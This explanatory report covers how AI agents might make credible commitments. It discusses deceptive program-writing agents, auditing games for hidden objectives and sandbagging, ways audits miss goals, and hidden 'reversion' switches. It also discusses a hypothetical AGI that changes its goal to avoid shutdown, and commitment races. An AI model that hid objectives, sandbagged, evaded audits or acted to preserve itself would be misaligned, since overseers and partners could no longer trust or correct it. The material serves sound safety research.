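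In the second part of the study, agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game against each other. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, and before each rewrite they could read the opponent's previous program. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

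GPT-4o classified the strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied its logic. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones that often used feints, meaning programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. Agents of every kind earned most against cooperative ones, but the cooperative agents' losses were moderate.

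Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful kinds of agent spread. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable, so letting agents read each other's code did not reliably eliminate deception.

The programs also inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when agents relied more on how earlier games had gone. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can support cooperation without readable code.

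### Why a network's weights do not reveal its goal

A language model can write a short program to play a game for it, but the model itself is much harder to read than that program. The model's code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, called weights, that training produced. Two models can share the same code but pursue opposite aims because their weights differ. Someone with the weights can repeat every step of the model's arithmetic without finding any number that stands for its goal.

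Two agents could still confirm that they run the same model by checking that their weights match exactly. That doesn't make them allies, because they may have different instructions and serve different people.

Leskelä illustrates the difficulty with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped every connection between these neurons, but when she wrote, they still couldn't explain most of the worm's behavior. She doubts that a snapshot of a much larger network would reveal its intentions even to an observer far more capable than the network.

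She also considers whether advanced agents might redesign themselves to be readable, since agents that can prove their intentions can make more deals. If they do, early AI systems would be bad at making credible commitments and their successors much better. But an agent could rig something in its surroundings before the redesign, and inspecting the agent alone wouldn't reveal it. Dividing the agent into readable parts may not help much, because an untrustworthy agent could use a trustworthy part for a bad purpose.

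### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers test inspectors with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have an objective and conceal it, and auditors try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, a system that scores answers during training. Three of four human teams discovered this. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

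AI auditors found the same game harder. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools to examine its internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

A single model is a narrow test, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. There are four models per behaviour, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An auditing agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

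In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small set of extra weights that makes any of these variants describe its own behaviour. They could attach the same weights to a new variant and ask it what it had learned.

| Auditor | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, three with weights and training data | Marks and colleagues' model | 3 of 4 |
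| AI investigator with data search and internal tools | The same | 13% |
| Many such investigators, findings pooled | The same | 42% |
| AI agent with ordinary chat | AuditBench | 35.5% |
| AI agent that can also have the model continue varied texts | AuditBench | 58.0% |
| AI agent with an introspection adapter | AuditBench | 59% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that varied its prompts. Access to a partner's weights may therefore help Alice less than freedom to question it in unusual ways, although even having it continue raw text requires more control than an ordinary chat gives her.

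Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the hidden behaviour. The hardest models had learned it from example conversations and then been penalised for confessing. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly found that tools that read internal activity detected planted behaviours of equal strength much more easily after some kinds of training than after others. A developer might be able to choose training that leaves a goal readable, but a dishonest one could look for training that hides it.

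A clean audit result should reassure Alice more if the audit catches more dishonest agents. Suppose the audit never accuses an honest agent. If it catches 58% of dishonest ones, a clean result raises her belief that an agent is honest from 0.3 to just over 0.5. If it catches 22%, her belief rises only to about 0.35. Both beliefs are above the 1/3 she needs in the promise game, but below the 2/3 she would need if she stood to lose 8 from a broken promise.

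Real audits sometimes accuse honest agents. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama model, which falsely confessed on four of them, including to having a hidden objective. AuditBench can't measure how often such errors mislead an auditor, because all 56 of its models are hiding something. Shenoy and colleagues compared models that did and didn't *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. With the adapter attached, two models that sandbagged admitted to something like it in 33.0% of their answers, but similar models that didn't sandbag also did so in 15.8%. A single admission is therefore fairly weak evidence, since it is only about twice as likely from a model that sandbags as from one that doesn't.

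An audit can also find an agent's habits but miss the goal behind them. On a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 trained behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The adapter never revealed the objective that explained them all, which was to get high scores from the reward model. If Alice knew 16 of an agent's habits, she still might not be able to predict what it would do in a new kind of deal.

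Two other results from 2026 look better, but on easier problems. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compared models with a panel of reference models and identified the planted objectives in all six runs. These were objectives such as promoting an invented brand of mousse, which no reference model did, and the researchers already had prompts that brought the behaviour out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

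In all these games, researchers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviour may be easier to find than a goal that emerged gradually throughout a model's training.

### Self-reports and written reasoning

Alice could also ask the agent about its goal, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Researchers in 2026 treated such evidence as useful but incomplete. Shenoy and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that current models often report unreliably on themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests this is partly because training usually rewards models for accurate statements about the world but not about themselves. Even an honest model can describe its actions wrongly if it doesn't know why it took them. The paper proposes rewarding models for answers about themselves that match their behaviour, and using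 those answers alongside their written reasoning.

A bargaining partner can learn less from an agent's reasoning than a developer can. If the agent knows that Alice will read its reasoning, it can write whatever will persuade her, and its operator could edit the text before she sees it. The reasoning is then little better as evidence than the agent's own claims about its goals. Reasoning that the agent didn't expect her to see would be better evidence, but she would probably have to get it from the developer and trust the developer not to have changed it.

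### Auditors, arbitrators and chains of trust

Most agents won't let a rival search their weights and training data, but they might let an auditor do it and report the result. Alice then has to trust that the auditor is honest as well as skilled, and an auditor that depends on fees from the agents it inspects has a reason to pass them.

Leskelä instead proposes that the agents jointly build an arbitrator, far more capable than any of them, whose only task would be to judge whether their commitments are sincere. If several agents of similar ability watch the construction, none can easily bias the result. Agents that would never accept a ruler might accept the arbitrator because it wouldn't punish anyone. Even this system might not be able to infer a goal from a network's structure, so Leskelä expects it to rely partly on an agent's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

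The main obstacle is cost. In the promise game, a trusted promise is worth 6 to the agent and 4 to Alice, so together they would pay at most 10 to have it verified. If an inspection cost 1,000, it would have to support at least 100 such deals to cover its cost. Leskelä adds that agents might stop contributing once they had made their most valuable commitments, although by then they might no longer need the arbitrator.

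A less demanding method uses trust that already exists. In Leskelä's example, agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts agent C because they have a shared history. A and C can't read each other, but they can make agreements through B. Longer chains are possible, but each added link makes them weaker. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of each link, and one bad link ruins the chain. With ten links, her confidence in the chain is 35%, just enough for the promise game. With eleven, it falls to 31%, which is too low. If she stood to lose 8, she could accept at most three links.

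The agent in the middle, B, will want something for its help. Leskelä mentions the *Myerson value*, a rule for dividing joint gains that rewards agents for connecting others. If A and C can make a deal worth 10 only through B, the rule gives each of the three about 3.3. If A and C trusted each other directly, they would get 5 each. This payment gives B a reason to vouch for agents it doubts, unless B also shares the loss when one of them breaks a promise.

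Leskelä also considers training a new delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. This gives the other side evidence about how the delegate's incentives arose, which an audit of the finished model may not reveal. But someone still has to carry out what the delegate agrees to, and that may require a more general agent whose training nobody watched.

### Proof of which model is running

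Even if Alice accepts an auditor's report on a model, she also has to know that the model she is dealing with is the one audited, because a dishonest operator could submit one model for the audit and send another to bargain.

Cryptography offers a partial answer. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a *commitment scheme*, in which the sender gives the receiver a string that fixes a secret without revealing it. The sender can later reveal the secret and prove that it hasn't changed. A developer could publish such a string for a model's weights when the auditor examines them. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a stronger version, "commit-then-prove", in which the sender proves facts about the secret while keeping it hidden. In principle, a developer could prove that the audited weights produced a particular reply without revealing the weights.

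Hardware can do a similar job through *attestation*. A chip records which software it has loaded and signs the record with its built-in secret key. Alice can check the signature, but she has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

Neither method proves what the model's goals are. A cryptographic proof needs a precisely defined statement, such as "the model with these weights paid in 98 of 100 test deals". Nobody knows how to write "this model values keeping promises" as a calculation that a proof could cover. If the model is a skilled deceiver, a perfect attestation shows only that Alice is dealing with that deceiver. The proof also has to cover the agent's instructions, since the same model might keep its promises under one set and break them under another. It has to be repeated in case the operator changes the model or its instructions after the inspection.

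The proof does make an audit more useful, because one audit can cover thousands of deals if every partner can confirm that it is dealing with the audited model and instructions. An expensive audit may then become affordable.

The next table applies Leskelä's tests to the main methods, including automatic devices such as the retaliation systems described earlier. The rows on audits and attestation extend her tests to the evidence above.

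| Method | Many kinds of promise? | Any design of agent? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Yes | No, the agent must be simple enough to read | Low to read, but simplicity may limit ability |
| Audit of a neural network | Yes, but unreliably | Partly, since results vary with training | Moderate to high |
| Jointly built arbitrator | Yes | Mostly | Probably very high |
| Chain of trust | Only those the links can judge | No, links often need shared parts or history | Low |
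| Automatic device | No, only simple ones | Yes | Often low, but mistakes can be expensive |
| Attestation | None by itself | Mostly, given suitable hardware | Lower when many partners share an audit |

The methods that can handle a complicated trade require either an agent that is easy to read or a lot of work by someone else.

### Private information

An agent may have honest reasons to refuse inspection. Its goal can reveal the most it would pay, and a partner that knows this can charge exactly that much.

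Suppose Alice sells a part that costs her 4, and the most the agent will pay is equally likely to be 8 or 10. If she can't tell which, she charges 8, because the agent always buys at that price and she gains 4. Charging 10 would gain her 6 only half the time, an average of 3. An agent with a limit of 10 therefore pays 2 less than its limit. If Alice could see that limit, she would charge the agent the full 10.

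Even the option of proving a limit can hurt the agent, because of the unravelling described earlier. If agents with a limit of 8 proved it, an agent that stayed silent would reveal that its limit was 10. Everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium, so the harm isn't certain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, where one party prefers to keep the other uninformed. It finds that in some equilibria the party with the evidence does worse than if it couldn't disclose it.

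But secrecy can also prevent good deals. If the lower limit is 6 instead of 8, Alice gains 3 on average by charging 10 and only 2 by charging 6, so she charges 10. An agent with a limit of 6 then walks away, and they lose a sale that could have benefited both. The agent has no reason to reveal its limit, because Alice would then charge that amount.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proposed *conditional disclosure* for such problems, in which an agent's program reveals private information only if the other side's program has committed to using it in an agreed way. Here, the agent's program could reveal its limit only to a program that will take no more than 80% of the total gain.

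| Agent's limit | Price | Alice's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Alice now averages 3.2 instead of 3. The agent gained nothing before, and now it gains something whatever its limit is. It can't profit by claiming a false limit, as long as its program can only disclose the true one.

To share information safely, each agent has to read enough of the other's program to see what it will do with that information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. The agents could instead submit both programs to an intermediary that runs them in private and announces only the price, but they would then have to trust the intermediary with both secrets.

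## Whether a changed goal will last

Even from a perfect inspection, Alice learns only what the agent's goal is at the time. In the promise game, any payment comes after she has played Nice, so she has to believe both that the changed goal is real and that it will last until payment is due. If she assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal being real and 0.5 to a real goal lasting, her chance of being paid is 0.4, which is enough for her to play Nice. If the second probability is only 0.4, her chance is 0.32, which is slightly too low.

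Long-term promises need very durable goals. Suppose Alice is certain that the goal is real but thinks it has a 5% chance of disappearing each month. She can accept a promise due within 21 months, when the goal would still have about a 34% chance of existing. If she stood to lose 8 from a broken promise, she could wait only seven months. Threats are more vulnerable to this kind of change, because the rival chooses when to attack and can wait if it expects the agent's punitive weight to disappear.

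### Reversion

An agent that changes its goal to win trust has a reason to make the change temporary. *Reversion* is a return to the original goal after others have come to trust the new one. The outcome is worth 6 to the agent under its original goal if it pays Alice, but 10 if it reverts after she has played Nice and before it pays. Miller and colleagues suggest that, before the change, the agent could hide a computer virus near its own code that would later restore the original goal.

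The virus would have to work against the agent's will, because an agent that gives enough weight to Alice's welfare wants to pay her and so doesn't want its old goal back. In Miller and colleagues' story, the paperclip-maximising AGI remembers leaving no such switch, but realises that its past self might have given it false memories, so it spends a lot of computing power searching for one. It even considers destroying itself to make sure it never changes back, but decides the risk is too small to justify that.

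Alice therefore learns little about reversion by questioning the agent, because it can honestly say that it intends to pay and knows of no switch. Reading its goal would only confirm that intention. She would have to find the switch, which could be anywhere the agent could reach before the change.

The agent's own search may not be thorough either. Under the changed goal, reversion would lower its score in this deal by 6*w* − 4, where *w* is its cooperative weight. That is 0.8 at a weight of 0.8 and only 0.2 at a weight of 0.7, whereas reversion would raise the score under the original goal by 4 in either case. An agent just above the 2/3 threshold will keep its promise if nothing interferes, but has little reason to protect the goal that makes it do so. An agent that expects many more deals would have more reason.

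Miller and colleagues predict that many kinds of AGI will take precautions against reversion, and they count the need for these precautions as a drawback of changing goals. If a change would be worth 6 to the original goal and the precautions reduce its value by 2, it is worth 4. It is worth even less if Alice still has doubts. These arguments are all about hypothetical systems.

### How two improvements can defeat the original goal

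An agent can also lose its original goal without any hidden switch, through a series of changes it makes willingly. In an example from Miller and colleagues, the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers first adopt their half-and-half goal. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

| What happens | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the half-and-half goal |
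|---|---|---|---|
| The two never ally | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| They ally | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| They ally, then fight the third agent | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| They ally, then adopt its goal | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The paperclip maximiser makes the first change because 60 paperclips are better than 40. When the threat comes, it judges by its new half-and-half goal, under which 50 is better than 20, so it makes the second change too. It now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. If it had still held its original goal when the threat came, it would have fought, because 20 paperclips are better than none.

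Miller and colleagues propose a guard against this. When the agent first changes its goal, it also gives itself a massive penalty for any later change that would leave it worse off by its original goal. If it does this every time, it will make only changes that leave it no worse off by any of its past goals. In the example, the agent would refuse the third agent's demand. If the third agent knew about the guard, it might not make the demand, since the threat couldn't work. If it did make the demand, there would be a war.

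The guard protects the agent's past goals, but the thumbtack maximiser's original goal isn't one of them. Suppose a newcomer offers the agent enough steel for 150 paperclips if it drops thumbtacks from its goal, and that no thumbtacks would then get made. Paperclips would rise from 60 to 150, and the half-and-half score from 60 to 75. The change scores higher on both of the agent's past goals, so the guard allows it. A thumbtack maximiser that foresaw this would be wary of the alliance.

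Miller and colleagues see a further problem in that the agent might limit how firmly its future self can lock in a new goal, because keeping later versions flexible serves the original goal. They point out that a thumbtack maximiser will not necessarily trust a fondness for thumbtacks that the next change could easily erase.

The partner could ask for its own veto, so that no later change may reduce the expected number of thumbtacks. The alliance would then reject both the newcomer's offer and the third agent's demand. But this rigidity might force it to fight a war that both members, given the goal they now share, would prefer to avoid.

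Some later changes only dilute a partner's share. In the story, the AGI adds the rest of humanity to its goal, and its programmers' share falls from a half to a third. The guard might allow this because the AGI makes the change to avoid being turned off, and it couldn't make paperclips if it were off. The programmers may not mind, since they are part of humanity, but another kind of partner might.

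### What a record is still worth

A partner who can't tell whether a goal will last might look at the agent's past behavior, but Miller and colleagues argue that reputation weakens when agents can change their goals. Suppose a selfish agent expects five more deals after its current one with Alice, each worth 6 if its partners trust it. If it can't change its goal and nobody deals with a cheat, it gets 10 by cheating Alice and 6 + 30 = 36 by paying everyone. If it can cheat her and then win back everyone's trust with a visible change of goal, it gets 10 + 30 = 40, so protecting its reputation is no longer a reason to pay her.

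This calculation assumes that later partners ignore the broken promise once the agent has a new goal. If the agent lost even one of the five deals, it would lose 6, more than the 4 it gained by cheating. Later partners have good reason to be wary, because the broken promise is also evidence about the person or process that decides when the goal changes, and that person or process is still there after the change.

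Suppose 10% of those who control agents leave a displayed goal in place, and their agents pay 90% of the time. The other 90% often switch the goal back, and their agents pay 20% of the time. A stranger's agent then has a 27% chance of paying Alice, so she plays Mean. If she knows of one earlier payment, the chance rises to about 43% and she plays Nice. If she knows of one broken promise, it falls to 21%. A record of past deals is useful even if the agent has a different goal in each one.

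A record of honest dealing is less useful when the next deal is much larger than the earlier ones. Leskelä argues that an agent planning for the very long term would be honest while the stakes are low, regardless of how it intends to behave when they are high. In a contest where the winner can eliminate its rivals, the agent also expects fewer later deals as the stakes rise, so it has less reason to protect its reputation.

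Alice can also try to predict the next change. Miller and colleagues note that agents will change their goals to influence how others treat them, which makes the changes partly predictable. If a much richer partner than Alice appears, she should expect the agent's goal to move towards that partner.

### When a principal sets the goal

In 1985, John Vickers formally analysed strategic delegation, the use of a delegate whose goals differ from the principal's. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who care only about profit but can reward their managers for both profit and sales revenue.

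Suppose firms A and B sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, each unit costs 40 to make, and the managers choose their outputs at the same time. A's owner tells the manager to maximise a mixture of 62.5% profit and 37.5% revenue. Costs count for only 62.5%, so the manager behaves as if each unit cost 25. B's manager knows this, expects a lower price, and cuts output.

| Managers' goals | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
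|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| A's pursues the mixture, B's maximises profit | 30 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| A's seems to pursue the mixture but maximises profit | 22.5 | 15 | 506 | 338 |

A's owner earns more profit by employing a manager who wants something other than profit alone. If both owners use the best mixture of goals against each other, however, each earns only 288. Which change in goals helps depends on the kind of competition. When firms sell different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners discourage sales instead, so that their managers charge more and rivals raise their prices too.

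Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's incentives. They defend this by arguing that firms seldom change such contracts and that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome of a game the only equilibrium of the game between the delegates.

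### When the principal can secretly rewrite the instructions

The last row of the table shows why B should be suspicious. Once B has cut its output to 15, A's owner earns the most, 506, by privately telling the manager to maximise profit, which means making 22.5 units. But if B expects A to make 22.5, it will make 18.75 instead of 15. A's owner will then want about 20.6, and B will adjust again. The process ends with both firms making 20 and earning 400, as if nobody had delegated.

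Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concludes more generally that contracts outsiders can't see don't work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and delegate, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms the parties wrote for another purpose, such as sharing risk, may also commit the delegate. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes other situations where hidden delegation still helps. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or direct orders, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to see the instructions.

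The order of moves matters too. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a game in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If accepted, a low offer gives the proposer 5 and the responder 1, and a high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 5. Rejection gives both nothing. A responder acting for itself would accept the 1, so the proposer makes the low offer. But the responder could instead hire a delegate under a contract that pays a fee only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. The proposer can see the delegate but not the contract. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should infer a tough contract, because nobody would pay for a delegate who plays just as they would.

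This reasoning fails if the responder can rewrite the contract for free. Once the low offer has arrived, the responder and its delegate can share a gain of 1 by agreeing to accept it. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation then has no commitment power, even if the original contract was public, provided the responder and delegate have the same information. If rewriting costs at least 1, the responder and delegate gain nothing by it, and the tough contract can still work. In *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont similarly finds that a firm can't use a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market if the firm and workers can renegotiate after the competitor enters and neither has private information.

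A commitment can survive if the person who has to approve a rewrite can't check the reason for it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) analyse such cases in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. To adapt their example to the same game, suppose the responder has agreed to pay a third party 1.5 whenever it accepts an offer. It then loses 0.5 by accepting a low offer and keeps 3.5 from a high one, so it rejects low offers. When a low offer arrives, both would gain by reducing the fee to 0.5. But the third party can't see the offer, and the responder would ask for the same reduction after a high one. The third party therefore refuses, and the proposer has to make the high offer. They show that this doesn't work in every game.

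These results are theorems about ideal players, and there is little experimental evidence. Koçkesen and Ok mention a 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people played a similar game through delegates. Its results didn't fit any of the theories well, but the players had to delegate, so the experiment is a poor test of what a decision to delegate reveals.

### Operators of language-model agents

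The operator of a language-model agent can replace the model or rewrite its instructions in seconds and at almost no cost, without having to hide a virus or persuade a manager to accept a new contract. Fershtman and Judd's assumption that contracts seldom change therefore fits these agents poorly. An instruction that Alice read yesterday is closer to one of Katz's hidden contracts.

In the promise game, the operator gains 4 by restoring the selfish instructions once Alice has played Nice. If its agent has 1,000 such deals open, a single edit gains the operator 4,000. A fixed penalty that would deter cheating in one deal may be far too small to deter cheating in all of them. The operator could instead put down a deposit of more than 4 per deal, which it forfeits if the agent doesn't pay. The total deposit would then grow with the amount the operator could gain by cheating.

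Alice could instead rely on a hosting company that runs the agent and refuses to change its instructions until all open deals are settled. Gerratana and Koçkesen's example suggests that the host should refuse even reasonable-sounding requests if it can't check the reasons behind them. Without such a host, Alice can confirm which model and instructions are running just before she moves. But the agent pays after she moves, and its model or instructions could be switched in between.

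Even an honest operator may be unable to keep an agent's goal fixed. If the developer withdraws the model or retrains it, the same instructions may produce different behaviour. Before relying on a promise that falls due in a year, Alice would need to know how often the developer replaces its models and whether the operator can keep using the old one.

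## When every agent adjusts its goals to gain an advantage

A change of goal that benefits one agent can leave everyone worse off once others copy it. Suppose that agents meet in pairs for the earlier negotiation over $100, and any of them can visibly bind itself to refuse less than $80. Two flexible agents, which haven't bound themselves, get $50 each. A flexible agent that meets a bound one accepts $20, because refusing would leave it with nothing.

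| Agent | Partner is flexible | Partner is bound | Average if a share *h* of partners are bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | $50 | $20 | 50 − 30*h* |
| Bound | $80 | $0 | 80(1 − *h*) |

Binding pays when

80(1 − *h*) > 50 − 30*h*, which means *h* < 0.6.

If few agents are bound, others gain by binding themselves too, until 60% are bound. Both kinds of agent then average $32, so a bound agent gains nothing by becoming flexible again. If nobody were bound, every agent would get $50. The loss comes from the 36% of meetings in which both agents are bound and get nothing.

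Agents also have a reason to demand more than $80. When 60% of agents are bound to $80, a newcomer that refuses anything below $99 averages $39.60 if flexible agents will accept $1. If every bound agent demanded $99, bound agents would settle at 98% of the population and the average payoff would fall to about $2.

A population of agents that all refuse less than $50 would be safer, since anyone who demanded $80 from them would get nothing. But as long as no one demands more than $50, flexible agents do just as well as these fair-minded ones and could gradually replace them. Once more than 62.5% of agents are flexible, demanding $80 again earns more on average than demanding $50.

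### The race to commit first

So far, each agent has chosen its goal without knowing what its partner will do. If one can commit to a goal before the other chooses, it gets $80 and leaves the other with $20. Clifton compares this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in full view of the other wins, unless the other has just done the same.

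Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that this competition could push AI systems into committing too soon. An agent that looks only at future consequences will give in to a credible threat, however unfair, and will make threats when it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before its rivals do, although they would all benefit from thinking for longer. The outcome depends on what each agent knows when it decides, so an agent can lose the race by learning of a rival's commitment before making its own.

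The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes a simple case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the two demands add up to more than the whole.

The danger remains even when the agents mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs each modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, this difference leads them into war.

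Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 tonnes of steel. A can use all of it, B can use at most 50 tonnes, and neither gets any if they disagree. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 tonnes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of what each could use. If each agent has bound itself to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to 117 tonnes.

One objection is that AI systems might rarely get into costly fights, since people fairly rarely do. Kokotajlo replies that a person can't commit to lifelong revenge at will, but an AI system might be able to by altering its code. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. His argument also depends on others being able to read commitments quickly. If a flexible partner doesn't notice that an agent is bound, it will offer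 $50, and the agent will refuse and get nothing. Audits today are slow and unreliable, so an agent would often gain little by binding itself first.

Better inspection could make the race more or less dangerous. Clifton points out that a country that monitors its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is ready. But the rival has less reason to build one that nobody can see.

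### A model of the stages

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes where commitments enter a negotiation between two AI systems. The model has two phases.

In the *pre-bargaining phase*, each agent settles on a program that will bargain for it. At any moment it can do one of three things:

1. It can credibly commit to some limit on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or commit to one complete program.
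2. It can open or close a channel through which it learns what the other has committed to.
3. It can prepare, for example by thinking about strategy or developing better ways to make commitments.

The phase ends once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The agents' own decisions determine when this happens, so no outside deadline is needed.

In the *bargaining phase*, the programs report their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They then either divide the resource or carry out those fallback plans, which may include fighting. A program can respond to the other program, for example by demanding everything if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and insisting on half otherwise.

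The second action shows why an agent might prefer not to know something. In the $100 split, A gains from committing itself only if B will see the commitment and give way. If B closes its channel until it has committed to a program of its own, A has less reason to make a greedy commitment. But A can close its channel too, and both may then commit without seeing what the other has done.

The model leaves out several things covered earlier, including doubtful commitments, private information, reputation and the choices of human developers. The 60% result also assumes that the agents reach an equilibrium, but the model itself doesn't assume this. If every agent believes that only 30% of the others are bound, each expects $56 from binding and $41 from staying flexible, so they all bind themselves and get nothing.

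Experience might correct such beliefs, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026) argues that past behaviour is an uncertain guide to a new, high-stakes negotiation, because the other agent's beliefs will have changed and the earlier dealings may have mattered much less.

### Conditional and delayed commitments

B can avoid a clash by checking whether its partner is bound before binding itself. Suppose that 60% of partners are bound, whatever B does. If B checks first, it can accept $20 from bound partners and bind itself against flexible ones, for an average of $44. If it binds itself without checking, it averages $32.

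DiGiovanni explains why B might still refuse to look. A partner that knows B looks first, and that B probably does so to adapt, has a reason to demand more. If every partner responded by binding itself, B would get only $20. In this example, looking first is better than binding blindly only if fewer than 80% of partners would be bound when B looked.

A conditional commitment has the same weakness. B's program could demand $80 but accept $20 if the two demands are incompatible. A's program can check for that clause and demand $80 whenever B's program contains it. B might therefore prefer a program without the clause, even at some risk of getting nothing.

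Two agents that reason the same way might avoid the problem if each treats its own choice as strong evidence of what the other will choose. DiGiovanni doubts this will happen reliably, because agents with the same theory of rational choice can still notice different evidence or model the situation differently.

Another proposal is to delay when commitments become binding. Agents would publish their commitments in a shared system, where each would remain tentative for a fixed time, such as a minute. An agent could withdraw during that time, and whoever published second could make its decision depend on the first agent's. If A publishes a demand for $80 and B publishes the same demand a second later, B can choose to withdraw unless A does. A then keeps its demand and gets $80, and B gets $20, instead of both getting nothing.

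Agents would still race to publish first, but a near tie need not end in disaster. However, B could refuse to withdraw, hoping that A will back down. The greatest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system, because an agent could avoid the delay by committing immediately somewhere else.

Agents could also limit the damage when their demands add up to more than 100%. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that each agent cut the other's share to what its own demand leaves over, then destroy another half point for every point by which it ends up short of that demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting one that would give in, and lose nothing by trying.

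This rule works only for small overlaps. If both agents demand *D*%, each ends up with 200 − 3*D*, so demands of 60% leave each with 20%, and demands of two-thirds or more leave both with nothing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* now suggests only that its own solution might stop a small overlap from escalating, after its author found a possibly fatal flaw in the original argument in April 2025. Safe Pareto improvements would instead make a failed negotiation less harmful without settling who gets what. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) argues that sufficiently transparent agents could each have reason to use them.

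### When competition consumes the original goal

Miller and colleagues argue that severe competition could make agents give up almost everything they originally valued. They imagine many AGIs, each of which meets one randomly chosen other every day. The two can cooperate reliably only by showing each other suitable goals, and an agent gains more resources the more weight its goal puts on influencing others. Agents that fall behind don't survive. The argument has four assumptions:

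1. Many agents compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An agent that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die.
3. All the agents have the same technology.
4. They don't cooperate to reduce the competition.

Suppose each agent needs 100 units of resources to survive and divides its weight between its original goals and influencing others. It earns 100 units, plus half a unit for each percentage point its weight on influence is above the average, or minus half a unit for each point below. If every agent puts 50% of its weight on influence, they all earn 100. If one agent moves to 60%, it earns about 105 and raises the average, so the others earn just under 100 and must put more weight on influence to survive. When every agent has reached 100%, they each earn 100 again, but they no longer give any weight to their original goals.

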